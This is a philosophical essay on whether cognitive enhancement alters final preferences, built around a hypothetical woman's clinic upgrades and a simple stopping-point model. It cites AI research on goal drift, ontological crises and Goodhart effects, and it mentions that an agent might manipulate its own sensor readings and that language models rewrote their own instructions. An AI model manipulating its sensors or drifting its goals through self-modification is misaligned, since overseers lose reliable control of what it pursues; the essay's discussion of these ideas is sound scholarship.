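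This counts in favour of the upgrades only if they tend to correct errors. When a friend persuades Ana that she has been neglecting her sister, her concern shifts because she has noticed something. The clinic's side effect shifts her concern towards cells whether or not cells deserve it, so it can as easily spoil a good preference as repair a bad one. She could sensibly exempt changes that come from learning or argument and count only the others against an upgrade. The exemption would be hard to apply if, with a sharper mind, she also noticed reasons she had missed, because the shift towards cells would then be part correction and part drift.

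### Enhancing in order to conserve

Preferences and ways of life also change without enhancement, and a person who wants to keep them may need enhancement to do so. Davies mentions John Danaher among the writers who defend enhancement on conservative grounds. Danaher adopts Cohen's premise that we should keep our present values even when others might be better, and argues that automation threatens several of them, including meaningful work and a government whose decisions citizens can understand.

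One of Danaher's examples is a surgeon whose hospital buys robots that are more precise and never tire. Patients may do better, but the surgeon loses the work she has built her life around. If the hospital had instead paid for drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration, she might have kept up. Danaher concludes that a conservative should prioritize biomedical enhancement. He concedes that resisting the machines as well would probably conserve more, but doubts that this is feasible.

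Pugh and colleagues make a similar point about private life. People lose memory and hearing as they age, and love often fades, so a drug that kept two partners attached to each other would preserve something they both cherish.

Given these arguments, Ana should measure her loss by comparing the preferences she would have after an upgrade with those she would have without it, not by assuming that refusing would leave her preferences unchanged. Suppose that ten years of ordinary life would reduce her friends' share of her concern from 50 per cent to 40, and that some treatment would sharpen her memory and hold the share at 48. With a k of 4, she loses 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 by refusing and 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 by accepting, so her liking for stability is a reason to accept the treatment.

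But Danaher's argument mostly concerns practices and institutions, and a practice can survive while the people in it stop caring about it. The surgeon might keep her post thanks to a drug that also left her bored by surgery. Danaher responds to a related worry by proposing that we select the enhancements that help conserve the values in question. That supports using the treatment for fading friendships, but not the upgrades Ana's clinic is selling, which would weaken the affection she wants to keep.

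### Whether the preference protects itself

If Ana values the stability of her final preferences for its own sake, then wanting that stability is itself one of her final preferences, and she wants to keep it too. She would refuse a free pill whose only effect was to stop her minding change. The pill would remove that preference, and after taking it she would go on to accept further changes that she now counts as losses.

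This reasoning is consistent as an account of what Ana will do, given that she wishes for stability. It would be circular as a proof that Ravi should value stability too, since every step assumes a wish he lacks. Other preferences give those who hold them a similar reason to keep them. A woman who wanted only to count ceiling tiles would turn down a cure, and an agent that wanted its preferences to change as often as possible would have a reason to keep that one preference fixed. Since this is as true of foolish preferences as of wise ones, it is no evidence that valuing stability is wise. To show that it is, Ana has to return to her grounds for valuing it, and if she decided they were poor, she could give up the wish without contradiction.

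The wish is also ambiguous. Ana may want to keep the preferences she has today, or she may want, at any given time, to keep whichever preferences she has then. These wishes would lead to different choices if the clinic made an error and she woke up with the preferences of upgrade sixty. Nebel raises the same difficulty for Cohen's view by imagining that All Souls has just turned itself into, among other things, a Christian rock record label. So long as the new institution has some value, the bias towards existing things favours keeping it and gives no reason to bring the old college back. Similarly, if Ana wanted to keep whatever preferences she had at the time, she would decline the clinic's offer to restore her old ones. If she wanted to keep her original preferences, she would accept, provided that wish had survived the error.

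## How greater cognitive ability can change final preferences

Ana's clinic admits that its upgrades will change what she wants, but it hasn't told her why. She needs to know because some changes would be easier to prevent than others, and she might welcome some of them. Brain surgery may disturb emotion or motivation as a side effect. A better understanding of the world may leave an old preference without a clear object, and sharper reflection may expose conflicts among her preferences. Activities she now enjoys may also become too easy.

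### Side effects on emotion and motivation

In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a small region of the brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man, called Mr B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

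About half a year after the operation, Mr B. heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never been a great music lover, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones. After that, he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. Whenever his stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing.

Mantione and colleagues think the stimulation probably changed his taste directly. They also consider an indirect explanation, that relief from his illness made him more confident (he called himself "Mr. B. II") and the songs suited his new image of himself. His old taste returned when the current stopped, but that doesn't quite rule out the indirect explanation, because he may have lost some of his confidence at the same time.

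If the direct explanation is right, the change in Mr B.'s taste was neither an error nor a correction, because he hadn't discovered anything about the Rolling Stones and liking Johnny Cash isn't a mistake. Ana's shift from her friends to her cells would be similar if the surgery alone caused it. Other side effects are easier to regret. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions patients with Parkinson's disease who became hypersexual or apathetic after treatment.

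Whether surgeons could prevent such a side effect depends on where it arises. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two possibilities. If the current spills into neighbouring tissue, surgeons may be able to steer it away with newer, segmented electrodes and keep the benefit. If the intended target produces both the benefit and the side effect, adjusting the current will tend to strengthen or weaken them together. Ana should ask the clinic which applies to her upgrades. The problem is easier to avoid in the chess program, because its programmers can store its goal separately from the code that searches for moves.

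### Preferences that lose their object

What people and machines want depends on how they describe the world, and that description can turn out to be wrong. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies agents that replace their ontology, meaning their model of what the world contains. An agent has an ontological crisis if its goal was defined in terms of the old model and has no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc's example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms as basic objects, and it will have to work out what it is now supposed to do.

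De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal. For each state s in the new model, the agent estimates the probability that s corresponds to each state r in the old one, and then calculates

new utility of s = Σ P(r given s) × old utility of r

It chooses the probabilities so that each model, after translation, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor four squares long and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the new second square mostly with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about evenly between the old second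 and third. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

The same translation is less obviously right for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares, the fourth of the five squares would now be worth 1 to it and the third only about 0.5, so it would walk to the fourth. That is correct if it had wanted to be one step from the right-hand end, but a mistake if it had wanted to be two steps from the left-hand end. While it believed there were four squares, the third satisfied both goals, so it never had to choose between them.

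Ana could face the same problem. Suppose that after thirty upgrades she realises that "ageing" is a loose name for a dozen processes with little in common. She wanted to understand why cells age, but that preference doesn't determine whether she should study all twelve, pick the most harmful or find another subject. Her new belief corrects an error, but her new preference may be neither correct nor mistaken, because the old one didn't settle the matter. When the old preference does settle it, as it did for the agent that wanted to reach the end of the corridor, the agent has kept its goal and only restated it. Bostrom lists this among the reasons an agent might change how it represents a goal.

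Ana can't understand cells better and also keep her mistaken picture of them. She could at most decide in advance how to reinterpret her preferences. De Blanc similarly suggests that programmers could translate an agent's goal into every model it might adopt before they turn the agent on, but calls the method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models. The programmers could also define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories improve. De Blanc rejects this because the programmers care about the world, and the agent might learn to manipulate what its sensors report. Ana has a similar objection to redefining her wish for her friends' company as a wish for certain sights and sounds, because a sufficiently vivid dream would satisfy the new wish.

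### Conflicts that reflection exposes

Ana wants to be honest with her friends and never to hurt them. She forgets most of her white lies. With a better memory, she would recall every time she had falsely praised the first violinist's tuning, and she would see that she had been giving up honesty to spare her friends' feelings for years. She might then come to care less about honesty, or less about sparing their feelings.

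It is hard to say whether such a change could be a correction. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out a dilemma based on David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot change goals. If an agent revises a final goal for a reason, it must be judging that goal by some further standard, which looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent hasn't learned anything.

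Petersen answers that an agent can judge its goals by how well they fit with one another and with its beliefs. This standard has enough content to guide reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a machine that makes paperclips might find that its goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, so it has to revise something. People also fill in vague aims as they go. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, one could say that he has changed his final goal or that he always wanted happiness and has found a better route to it. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions. If he is right, Ana will sometimes be unable to tell whether she has discovered what she wanted or started to want something else.

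Resolving the conflict fixes a problem, since Ana cannot fully satisfy both wishes. But she would be equally consistent whether she gave up honesty or tact, so consistency alone isn't enough to decide between them. Petersen accepts that even someone who wanted to maximise suffering could have perfectly coherent goals. So when a sharper Ana gives up tact, she removes a conflict, but her new preference isn't necessarily better than the old one.

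Greater foresight can also force an agent to deal with a conflict it had ignored. Petersen discusses Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday but minds it in the usual way when Tuesday comes. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save money on anaesthetics. If she plans carefully, she will realise that she is going to cancel unless she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. She might decide that paying for the anaesthetic is simpler. Her intelligence would then have changed her behaviour, but perhaps not her odd preference.

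Ana could likewise keep both wishes and accept that she will often fail at one of them, as many people do. She could also decide now which matters more, so that her later self has a ranking to follow. But she would notice the conflict unless she gave up some of the added memory or reasoning.

### Activities that become too easy

Most adults have lost interest in noughts and crosses because they can see how to force a draw and have nothing left to work out. Agar expects radically enhanced people to lose interest in many adult pleasures in the same way, including ones that couples share. As Davies explains the view, enhanced people would enjoy more demanding activities but have less tolerance for the ones they enjoy now. After enough upgrades, Ana might find a Haydn quartet too simple to enjoy.

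Whether this changes a final preference depends on why she plays. If she wants a challenge, she can move on to harder music, and only an instrumental preference has changed. If she loves Haydn for its own sake, she loses a final preference when it begins to bore her. Her boredom doesn't show that she was wrong to love it, any more than an adult's boredom with noughts and crosses shows that a six-year-old is wrong to enjoy it. If she mainly wants her friends' company, she may not mind that the music is easy, just as a parent can happily play noughts and crosses for an hour to be with her child.

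Boredom also seems easier to separate from intelligence than the discovery of a conflict is. A chess program that wins every game has no less reason to play the next one, since its utility function doesn't penalise easy wins. People do tire of what they have mastered, but an intervention might alter this part of human motivation. Mantione and colleagues report that Mr B. played the same singer's songs for years and never tired of them, although repetition normally makes a song less enjoyable. One patient can't establish that the effect is repeatable. If it is, the clinic might be able to sharpen Ana's ear without diminishing her taste for Haydn, but it would have to adjust her motivation, which brings back the risk of side effects.

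### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a mind could be far more intelligent than Ana's and still love her friends. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A mind could be very good at all three while wanting only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

But an upgrade takes Ana from one pair of ability and goals to another:

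(present ability, present goals) → (greater ability, later goals)

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final preferences are possible. Even if an agent could be more intelligent and keep the same final preferences, a given upgrade may change them.

Bostrom qualifies the orthogonality thesis in ways that matter for minds that change. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complex goals. An intelligent mind could urgently want to be stupid, but if it can modify itself, it may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent the goals we want.

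The thesis does give Ana a reason to wait for a better clinic, although one may never open. If no general law makes every sufficiently clever mind stop caring about string quartets, a different method might preserve her preferences.

Petersen doubts that intelligence and goals are so independent. On this view, nobody can program a complex goal in full, so a machine has to learn the details by making its goals and beliefs cohere. It must also consider the goals of its makers and its successors. If it finds no sharp line between itself and these others, it will try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is close to ethical reasoning. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. The argument does not cover machines whose goals are too simple to need learning.

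The last step looks weak. Ana can see that her landlord is a person much like her, and understand exactly what he wants, without wanting it herself. Even if the argument works, it suggests that a cleverer Ana would take more account of other people, whereas the change that worries her is that the clinic's upgrades make her care less about her friends.

### Evidence from brain stimulation

Nobody has observed radical enhancement in a human, so there is no direct evidence of how it affects final preferences. The nearest evidence comes from treatments that alter the brain for other purposes. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is the best studied of these, but it relieves movement problems and doesn't make patients more intelligent. Ana can therefore learn something from it about side effects, but very little about the effects of reflection, new theories or boredom.

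Researchers disagree even about the side effects of deep brain stimulation. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that ethicists' claims went well beyond the data. Only 12.5 per cent of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality, identity or agency, and none of those eight studies had a control group. Gilbert and colleagues suggested that some patients may change because they find it hard to readjust socially once they are better, or because recovery uncovers psychiatric symptoms that the illness had hidden.

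Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agree that such changes appear to be rare, but they doubt that the trials Gilbert and colleagues want could identify the cause. Suppose a patient's symptoms and old personality both return when doctors switch off the current. The stimulation may have changed the personality directly, or relief from the symptoms may have changed it. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group of patients who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find, since doctors often turn to stimulation only after other treatments have failed. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues think the changes matter whatever causes them. In a reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), Gilbert and colleagues still treat the possibility that stimulation changes personality as a critical ethical concern and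 call for better ways of measuring such changes.

The cause matters more to Ana than to most of these patients. They usually have no equally effective alternative, but she is healthy and can wait. A more precise technique might solve the problem if the surgery alters her preferences directly, but it won't if they change because she has become more capable.

In the most reassuring of the newer studies, *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their partners rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and again six and twelve months later. Of the 49 patients with complete data, 27 had changed substantially on at least one characteristic at six months. Of their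 43 substantial changes, 38 were increases in a characteristic they valued. Only four patients reported a substantial loss, and the partners' ratings were similar.

Some of these gains may have been recoveries, since the average ratings after surgery moved towards how patients remembered themselves in the past. The method could also miss a new preference, because the ratings covered only characteristics that patients already had and valued. Mr B., for example, could have scored well on all three of his characteristics even if he had lost interest in the Rolling Stones.

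Two studies from 2025 are less encouraging, though their designs are weaker. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, to look back on whether the patient's personality had changed since treatment began, typically about four years earlier. Twelve patients thought they had become less extraverted, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, but several relatives thought the patient had become less so. Because patients and relatives can disagree in this way, Ana should probably ask her friends, as well as herself, whether she still cares about them after an upgrade.

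In *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, Arten and Hamdan (2025) compared 23 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, 23 patients who took only drugs, and 23 healthy people. Their average extraversion scores were 23.0, 27.6 and 29.8 respectively. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly on the other four traits. But the patients with stimulators had been ill for 17 years on average, compared with about nine for the other patients, and nobody had measured their personalities before surgery. Parkinson's disease can itself change mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* emphasises, so the longer illness may explain their lower extraversion.

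All three studies measured characteristics or traits, which are at best a rough guide to final preferences. A woman may become less outgoing but still want her old friends' company as much as before. She may also stay just as outgoing and stop wanting their company, a change that a personality questionnaire might not detect.

Patients' expectations may also affect how they experience a change. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, argues that people with Parkinson's disease want relief from their symptoms and don't expect a new personality, whereas people who seek neurological enhancement want psychological changes and can prepare for them. Brennan admits that the supporting data don't yet exist. The argument only partly fits Ana, who wants the better memory but not the new attitude to her friends. It may better fit psychiatric patients, whose doctors sometimes intend to change their emotions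 or dispositions. *Becoming more oneself?* reports the experiences of 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who were having deep brain stimulation, and its title suggests how a patient might welcome such a change as a correction.

### How much adults change anyway

Ana's preferences will change even if she refuses every upgrade, so she needs to know by how much. Most research compares people of different ages at one time, which makes it hard to separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly. One sample was 1,209 highly educated German peace activists, and another represented the German population. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, these surveys covered 18 and 26 years, far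 longer than most earlier studies. People's values kept developing through adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

An eight-year study of 270 young adults by Vecchione and colleagues, quoted in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, found "substantial stability" in basic values, although the participants were at an age when people often change jobs, homes and partners. The two results are compatible if values usually change slowly. According to *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, the likely causes of change include wars and economic crises, physical decline, and events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. None of this research tested the effect of greater cognitive ability. The studies also measured broad priorities such as openness to change, and Ana could shift her concern from her friends to her cells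 without changing her answers much.

People may be poor judges of how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personalities, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change in the next ten. People of every age seemed to think they had mostly finished changing, yet they typically reported more change over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the decade ahead.

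Later work makes this finding look less universal. In the four studies of *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change than they remembered, but Chinese participants expected about as much. Some expectations of stability may also be accurate. In one study in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years and expected no further rise. That roughly matches research on actual change, which finds that openness increases until adolescence and then levels off. The gap between remembered and predicted change could also arise because people exaggerate how much they have changed. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* broadly supports the original finding, but all its data come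 from Western democracies.

If Ana underestimates how much she will change, she may assume that refusing the upgrades would leave her as she is, and so blame them for changes that would have happened anyway. She may also underestimate the effects of the upgrades. She can avoid this second mistake by using the clinic's figures, but she can avoid the first only if the clinic also tells her how much people like her change without treatment.

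People seem wary of altering what they consider central to themselves. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they thought fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. But when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling a person's true self rather than improving it, participants no longer preferred the less fundamental enhancements.

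These choices involved imaginary drugs, but they suggest that people look mainly at the trait a product promises to improve. Ana's clinic offers faster reading and a better memory, which most people don't regard as core to who they are. Many customers might therefore readily accept the upgrades, even though they would refuse a pill that claimed only to make them care less about their friends.

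## Weighing greater ability against changed preferences

A cleverer Ana would be better at getting what she wants, but she would want slightly different things. Whether she has a best place to stop depends on how fast her ability grows compared with how fast her preferences change. A simple model, invented rather than taken from the literature, illustrates this with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

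Let Ana's ability today be 1. Overlap measures how far her later self's choices would serve her present final preferences, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Then

value of a future = ability × overlap

Ana judges every future by her present preferences, as a realistic agent does. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies the same standard to programs and lets them modify themselves only if doing so strictly increases the value, since a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. Staying as she is gives Ana a value of 1 × 1 = 1, so any upgrade has to be worth more than 1.

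### A single upgrade

Suppose first that the clinic offers only one operation, which triples her ability. With probability p she keeps her preferences. Otherwise she gets new ones that don't serve her present ones at all. The operation is worth

p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p

so she should accept if p is more than one third. At 50 per cent the operation is worth 1.5, and at 30 per cent it is worth only 0.9.

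If the new preferences had an overlap of 0.2 with her present ones, a p of one in six would be enough. But they could also oppose her present ones, like those of Omohundro's book lover who ends up burning books, and a scale that starts at 0 cannot represent that. If the changed Ana worked against her old preferences as effectively as she could have worked for them, the overlap would in effect be −1, and p would have to be above two thirds.

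By the same reasoning, an operation that multiplied her ability by a thousand would be worth having at odds of just over one in a thousand. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they can do so consistently if a thousand times the ability isn't worth a thousand times as much to them. Greater intelligence wouldn't give Ana more than one Thursday a week, so it probably isn't worth that much to her.

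### A series of upgrades

Now suppose that each of the clinic's hundred upgrades adds 1 to Ana's ability and multiplies the overlap by about 0.905. After n upgrades her ability is 1 + n and the overlap is e^(−0.1n), where e is the constant 2.718…, so

V(n) = (1 + n) × e^(−0.1n)

This drift is much faster than the clinic's description suggests, which brings the peak early in the series.

| Upgrades | Ability | Overlap | Value by present preferences |
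|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.67 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.45 | 4.04 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.41 | 4.07 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.37 | 4.05 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.14 | 2.84 |
| 37 | 38 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The value peaks at nine upgrades, and by the thirty-seventh Ana would have done better to take none. Calculus gives the same answer. The slope of the curve is

V′(n) = e^(−0.1n) × [1 − 0.1 × (1 + n)]

The first factor is always positive, so the value rises while 0.1 × (1 + n) is below 1, peaks at n = 9 and then falls. Ability has to rise by 10.5 per cent to make up for the overlap lost with each upgrade. The ninth upgrade raises ability from 9 to 10, or by 11.1 per cent, which is enough. The tenth raises it by only 10 per cent, which is slightly too little.

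For any drift rate r below 1, the peak is at

n = 1/r − 1

Ana should accept 19 upgrades if the rate r is 0.05 and 49 if it is 0.02. She can only take whole upgrades, so she should refuse even the first if r exceeds about 0.69, because doubling her ability would not make up for the lost overlap.

The curve is almost flat at the top, so eight or ten upgrades are worth only about half a per cent less than nine. Ana would lose more by misjudging r. If she believed that r was 0.05 and stopped at 19, she would lose about a quarter of what she could have had. All of this assumes that she does stop, but after nine upgrades she will make that decision with the preferences she has then.

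### When the stopping point moves or disappears

Ana also dislikes change in itself. If we subtract 0.2 per upgrade to account for this, n upgrades are worth V(n) − 0.2n, and the best whole number of upgrades falls from 9 to 6. Six upgrades are then worth 2.642 and five are worth 2.639, so the choice between them hardly matters.

She might instead expect part of her present concern to survive whatever the clinic does. Suppose that the overlap falls towards 0.3 but never below it:

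overlap = 0.3 + 0.7 × e^(−0.1n)

There is then no cutoff, because every upgrade increases the value. The gain shrinks to about 0.2 near the nineteenth upgrade, but all hundred together are worth about 30. Even with a floor of 0.05, the full hundred would be worth 5.05, compared with 4.39 at the best early stopping point. But she would first go through a long stretch in which she was worse off than if she had stopped early, with the value falling to 2.76 at about the forty-first upgrade. Whether she should stop early can therefore depend on a small remnant of concern that nobody could estimate reliably in advance.

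If r is 0, the overlap stays at 1 and the value is 1 + n. Her preferences then give her no reason to stop, unless she minds change for some other reason.

The way ability grows matters as much. If each upgrade helped less than the one before, so that ability rose with the square root of 1 + n, the peak would move from 9 upgrades to 4. If instead each upgrade multiplied her ability by a fixed factor, there would be no peak in the middle. She should take all hundred upgrades if each raised her ability by 15 per cent, because the gain would always exceed the lost overlap, and none if each raised it by 8 per cent, because the gain never would. A moderate amount of enhancement is best in this model only because each upgrade adds the same amount of ability while removing the same proportion of the overlap.

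Experiments in which language models repeatedly revise their own work give some idea of how these curves look in practice, though they measure text, not preferences. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its answers to 189 problems in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 rounds. Their drift index, which combines changes in meaning, wording, structure and statistical pattern, rose at first and levelled off after three to five rounds. That looks more like overlap falling to a floor than steady decay. Sahoo and colleagues still suggest stopping after perhaps five to seven rounds, because most of the improvement comes early.

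In the second experiment in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models tools to rewrite their own instructions and let them decide when to stop. The instructions continued to list honesty, clarity and curiosity as values, even in a run of more than 100 rewrites. The models differed greatly in when they stopped. Two Claude models always declared themselves finished, while GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs. The stated values were stable in both cases, so changes in them probably don't explain the difference. Stroganov cautions that the experiment measured the wording of the instructions, not the models' behaviour.

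The overlap between old and new preferences may also depend on ability. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) gave simulated agents a goal that differed from the true one and made them pursue it harder and harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the agents did better on the true goal at first and then worse. Similarly, students who badly want good marks may start cheating instead of learning more. So even if Ana's preferences changed once and then stayed fixed, she could still serve her old ones less well as she became cleverer. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that avoids the decline, but using it requires knowing roughly how far apart the two goals could be.

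### Tools that arrive before knowledge

Ana's clinic told her how much each upgrade would change her, but a real clinic might be able to perform the operation without knowing that. The philosopher Peter Suber expected people to be in this position one day, because manipulating the components of a brain is easier than understanding it. *Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber, 2002) covers deep self-modification, such as developing a second personality or becoming able to believe anything at will, and not mild effects like that of a cup of coffee.

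Suber thought that machines would be able to modify their own minds before humans could. A program that can edit its own code can make perfectly precise changes, but it may find the code for its own mind as baffling as people find much simpler programs. It could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but changing its code to make funnier jokes would take a lot of trial and error, which Suber considered about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery. A single misplaced parenthesis could disable the machine at once and leave it unable to understand or repair the damage.

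A machine that modifies itself also risks changing its desires. If it tries to become less narcissistic, it may end up more so. Even without such an accident, it may change its code in pursuit of one desire and acquire another as a side effect, then change its code in pursuit of the second and acquire a third. Suber calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason why it couldn't continue indefinitely. In the model, each step reduces the overlap again, but the machine doesn't know r. Suber's main question is whether other people may intervene, and he concludes that they shouldn't if the machine consents to each step and harms nobody else. But it could be imprudent for the machine to begin even if it has a right to do so without interference.

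Not knowing r isn't in itself a reason to stop sooner. Suppose Ana thinks r is equally likely to be 0.05, which would make 19 upgrades best, or 0.2, which would make 4 best. If she has to fix a number in advance, 14 upgrades have the highest average value, 4.18. If she knew that r was 0.125, the average of the two rates, she would stop at 7. She goes further when she is unsure because she would gain more from the later upgrades if drift were slow than she would lose if it were fast. But if drift turns out to be fast, 14 upgrades leave her with 0.91, less than she has now.

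If she learned the true rate in time, she would stop at 19 upgrades or at 4 and could expect 4.99 on average, which is 0.81 more than she can expect without knowing it. The first four upgrades are worth having at either rate, so she can take those, pause, and have somebody check whether the overlap is nearer 0.82 or 0.45.

Environmental economists use similar reasoning about whether to build on a wilderness. They call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in the theory of investment. Quasi-option value is what the learning is worth if one preserves the wilderness, while the option value in investment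 theory is the net value of preserving it. Ana needs the net value of pausing, because pausing delays the benefits of the next upgrade, and over a long pause she could lose more than the information is worth.

She would also be unwise to do the checking alone, because people can misjudge how preferences and personality change. *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* reports that over 13 years people came to care more about a partner's status and resources, although they believed they had come to care less. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, 887 Americans rated personality traits as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else they were asked about. But surveys that followed 166,971 people found that these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more.

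### Trying a change and going back

If Ana could undo an operation, she could accept much worse odds. Take the operation that triples her ability with a 30 per cent chance of leaving her preferences intact. If it is permanent, it is worth 0.9 and she should refuse. If she can return to her present state whenever it goes wrong, it is worth

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6

minus whatever the trial costs her. The difficulty is that the changed Ana would be content and would have no wish to go back. If the decision were hers, the operation would again be worth only 0.9.

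Suber suggests that a machine could keep a back-up and write a "living will" authorising others to restore it. It could also set the new code to expire after a fixed time, or try the change on a copy. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Devil's Offers* proposes a variant modelled on Windows XP, which restores the old screen resolution after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one. That works for screens because someone who can't see the screen can't confirm the change, but the changed Ana could confirm hers, and would. A time limit that expires regardless of what she wants by then is safer, since the restored Ana can look at the records, talk to her friends and decide whether to repeat the upgrade.

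The other safeguards also have problems. In Suber's view, restoring a competent and contented machine against its will is paternalism, unless the machine agreed in advance and clearly defined what counts as a botched change. Ana's living will would therefore have to specify how much change was too much, which she doesn't know. If a copy is also a person, the original and the modified version may each want to erase the other, and Suber thinks the question of murder then overrides the question of self-modification.

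Deep brain stimulation is the closest people have to a reversible change of this kind. Patients can adjust the current or turn it off with a remote control, as *Losing Meaning* describes. But Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, points out that the surgery itself isn't easily reversible, and that even non-surgical treatments might change the brain permanently. Richter also says it is unsettled whether doctors should ask for a patient's consent with the current on or off. Ana would have to settle the same question before a trial, because she might give different answers in the two states.

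Adjusting a modification can be a better response to a bad side effect than reversing it. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* (Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen, 2017) reviews Parkinson's patients who became reckless, aggressive or manic during deep brain stimulation. Their doctors mostly kept the stimulation, because it had restored so much movement, and adjusted the settings or the drugs. In the model, this reduces r while keeping the gain in ability.

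One of these patients, a 63-year-old man whose family had thought him extremely stingy, began gambling within a month of treatment. He ran up debts, his house was sold, and his wife wanted a divorce. The urge stopped after doctors changed his medication, so the stimulation may not have been the main cause. His old attitude to money returned, but he didn't get the house back. Suber similarly points out that machines might do permanent harm to others during a temporary change, and suggests that they experiment only when they have no important work to do. If Ana stopped turning up on Thursdays during a six-month trial, the quartet might have found another viola player by the time she recovered.

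### Whether overlap can be measured

So far the overlap has simply been a given number. To calculate it, Ana would need to know what her later self would choose and how good those choices would be by her present preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines a quantity of this kind, called best-response distance, for programs that estimate what someone wants. For a single choice it is

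loss = value of the best choice − value of the choice the other preferences favour

where the original preferences determine both values.

Suppose Ana divides her free time between her friends and her cells. She cares about them equally, and a share x of her time spent on either is worth √x, so each extra hour adds less. Her best choice is to give half her time to each, which is worth 0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.71. After sixty upgrades, her concern is 20 per cent for her friends and 80 per cent for her cells, and she would spend only about 6 per cent of her time with her friends. By her present preferences, that division is worth 0.61, a loss of 0.10. Dividing 0.61 by 0.71 gives an overlap of 0.86.

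After all hundred upgrades she would care only about cells, but the overlap would still be 0.71, because she cares about cells now. If each upgrade raised her ability by 1, as before, she should take them all. That conclusion depends on how she weighs her friends against discoveries about cells. If her friends gave up on her because she spent so little time with them, the overlap after sixty upgrades would be 0.69. If no discovery about cells could make up for losing them, it would be close to 0. The same shift in concern could go with any of these three figures, so the clinic can't work out the overlap from the shift alone.

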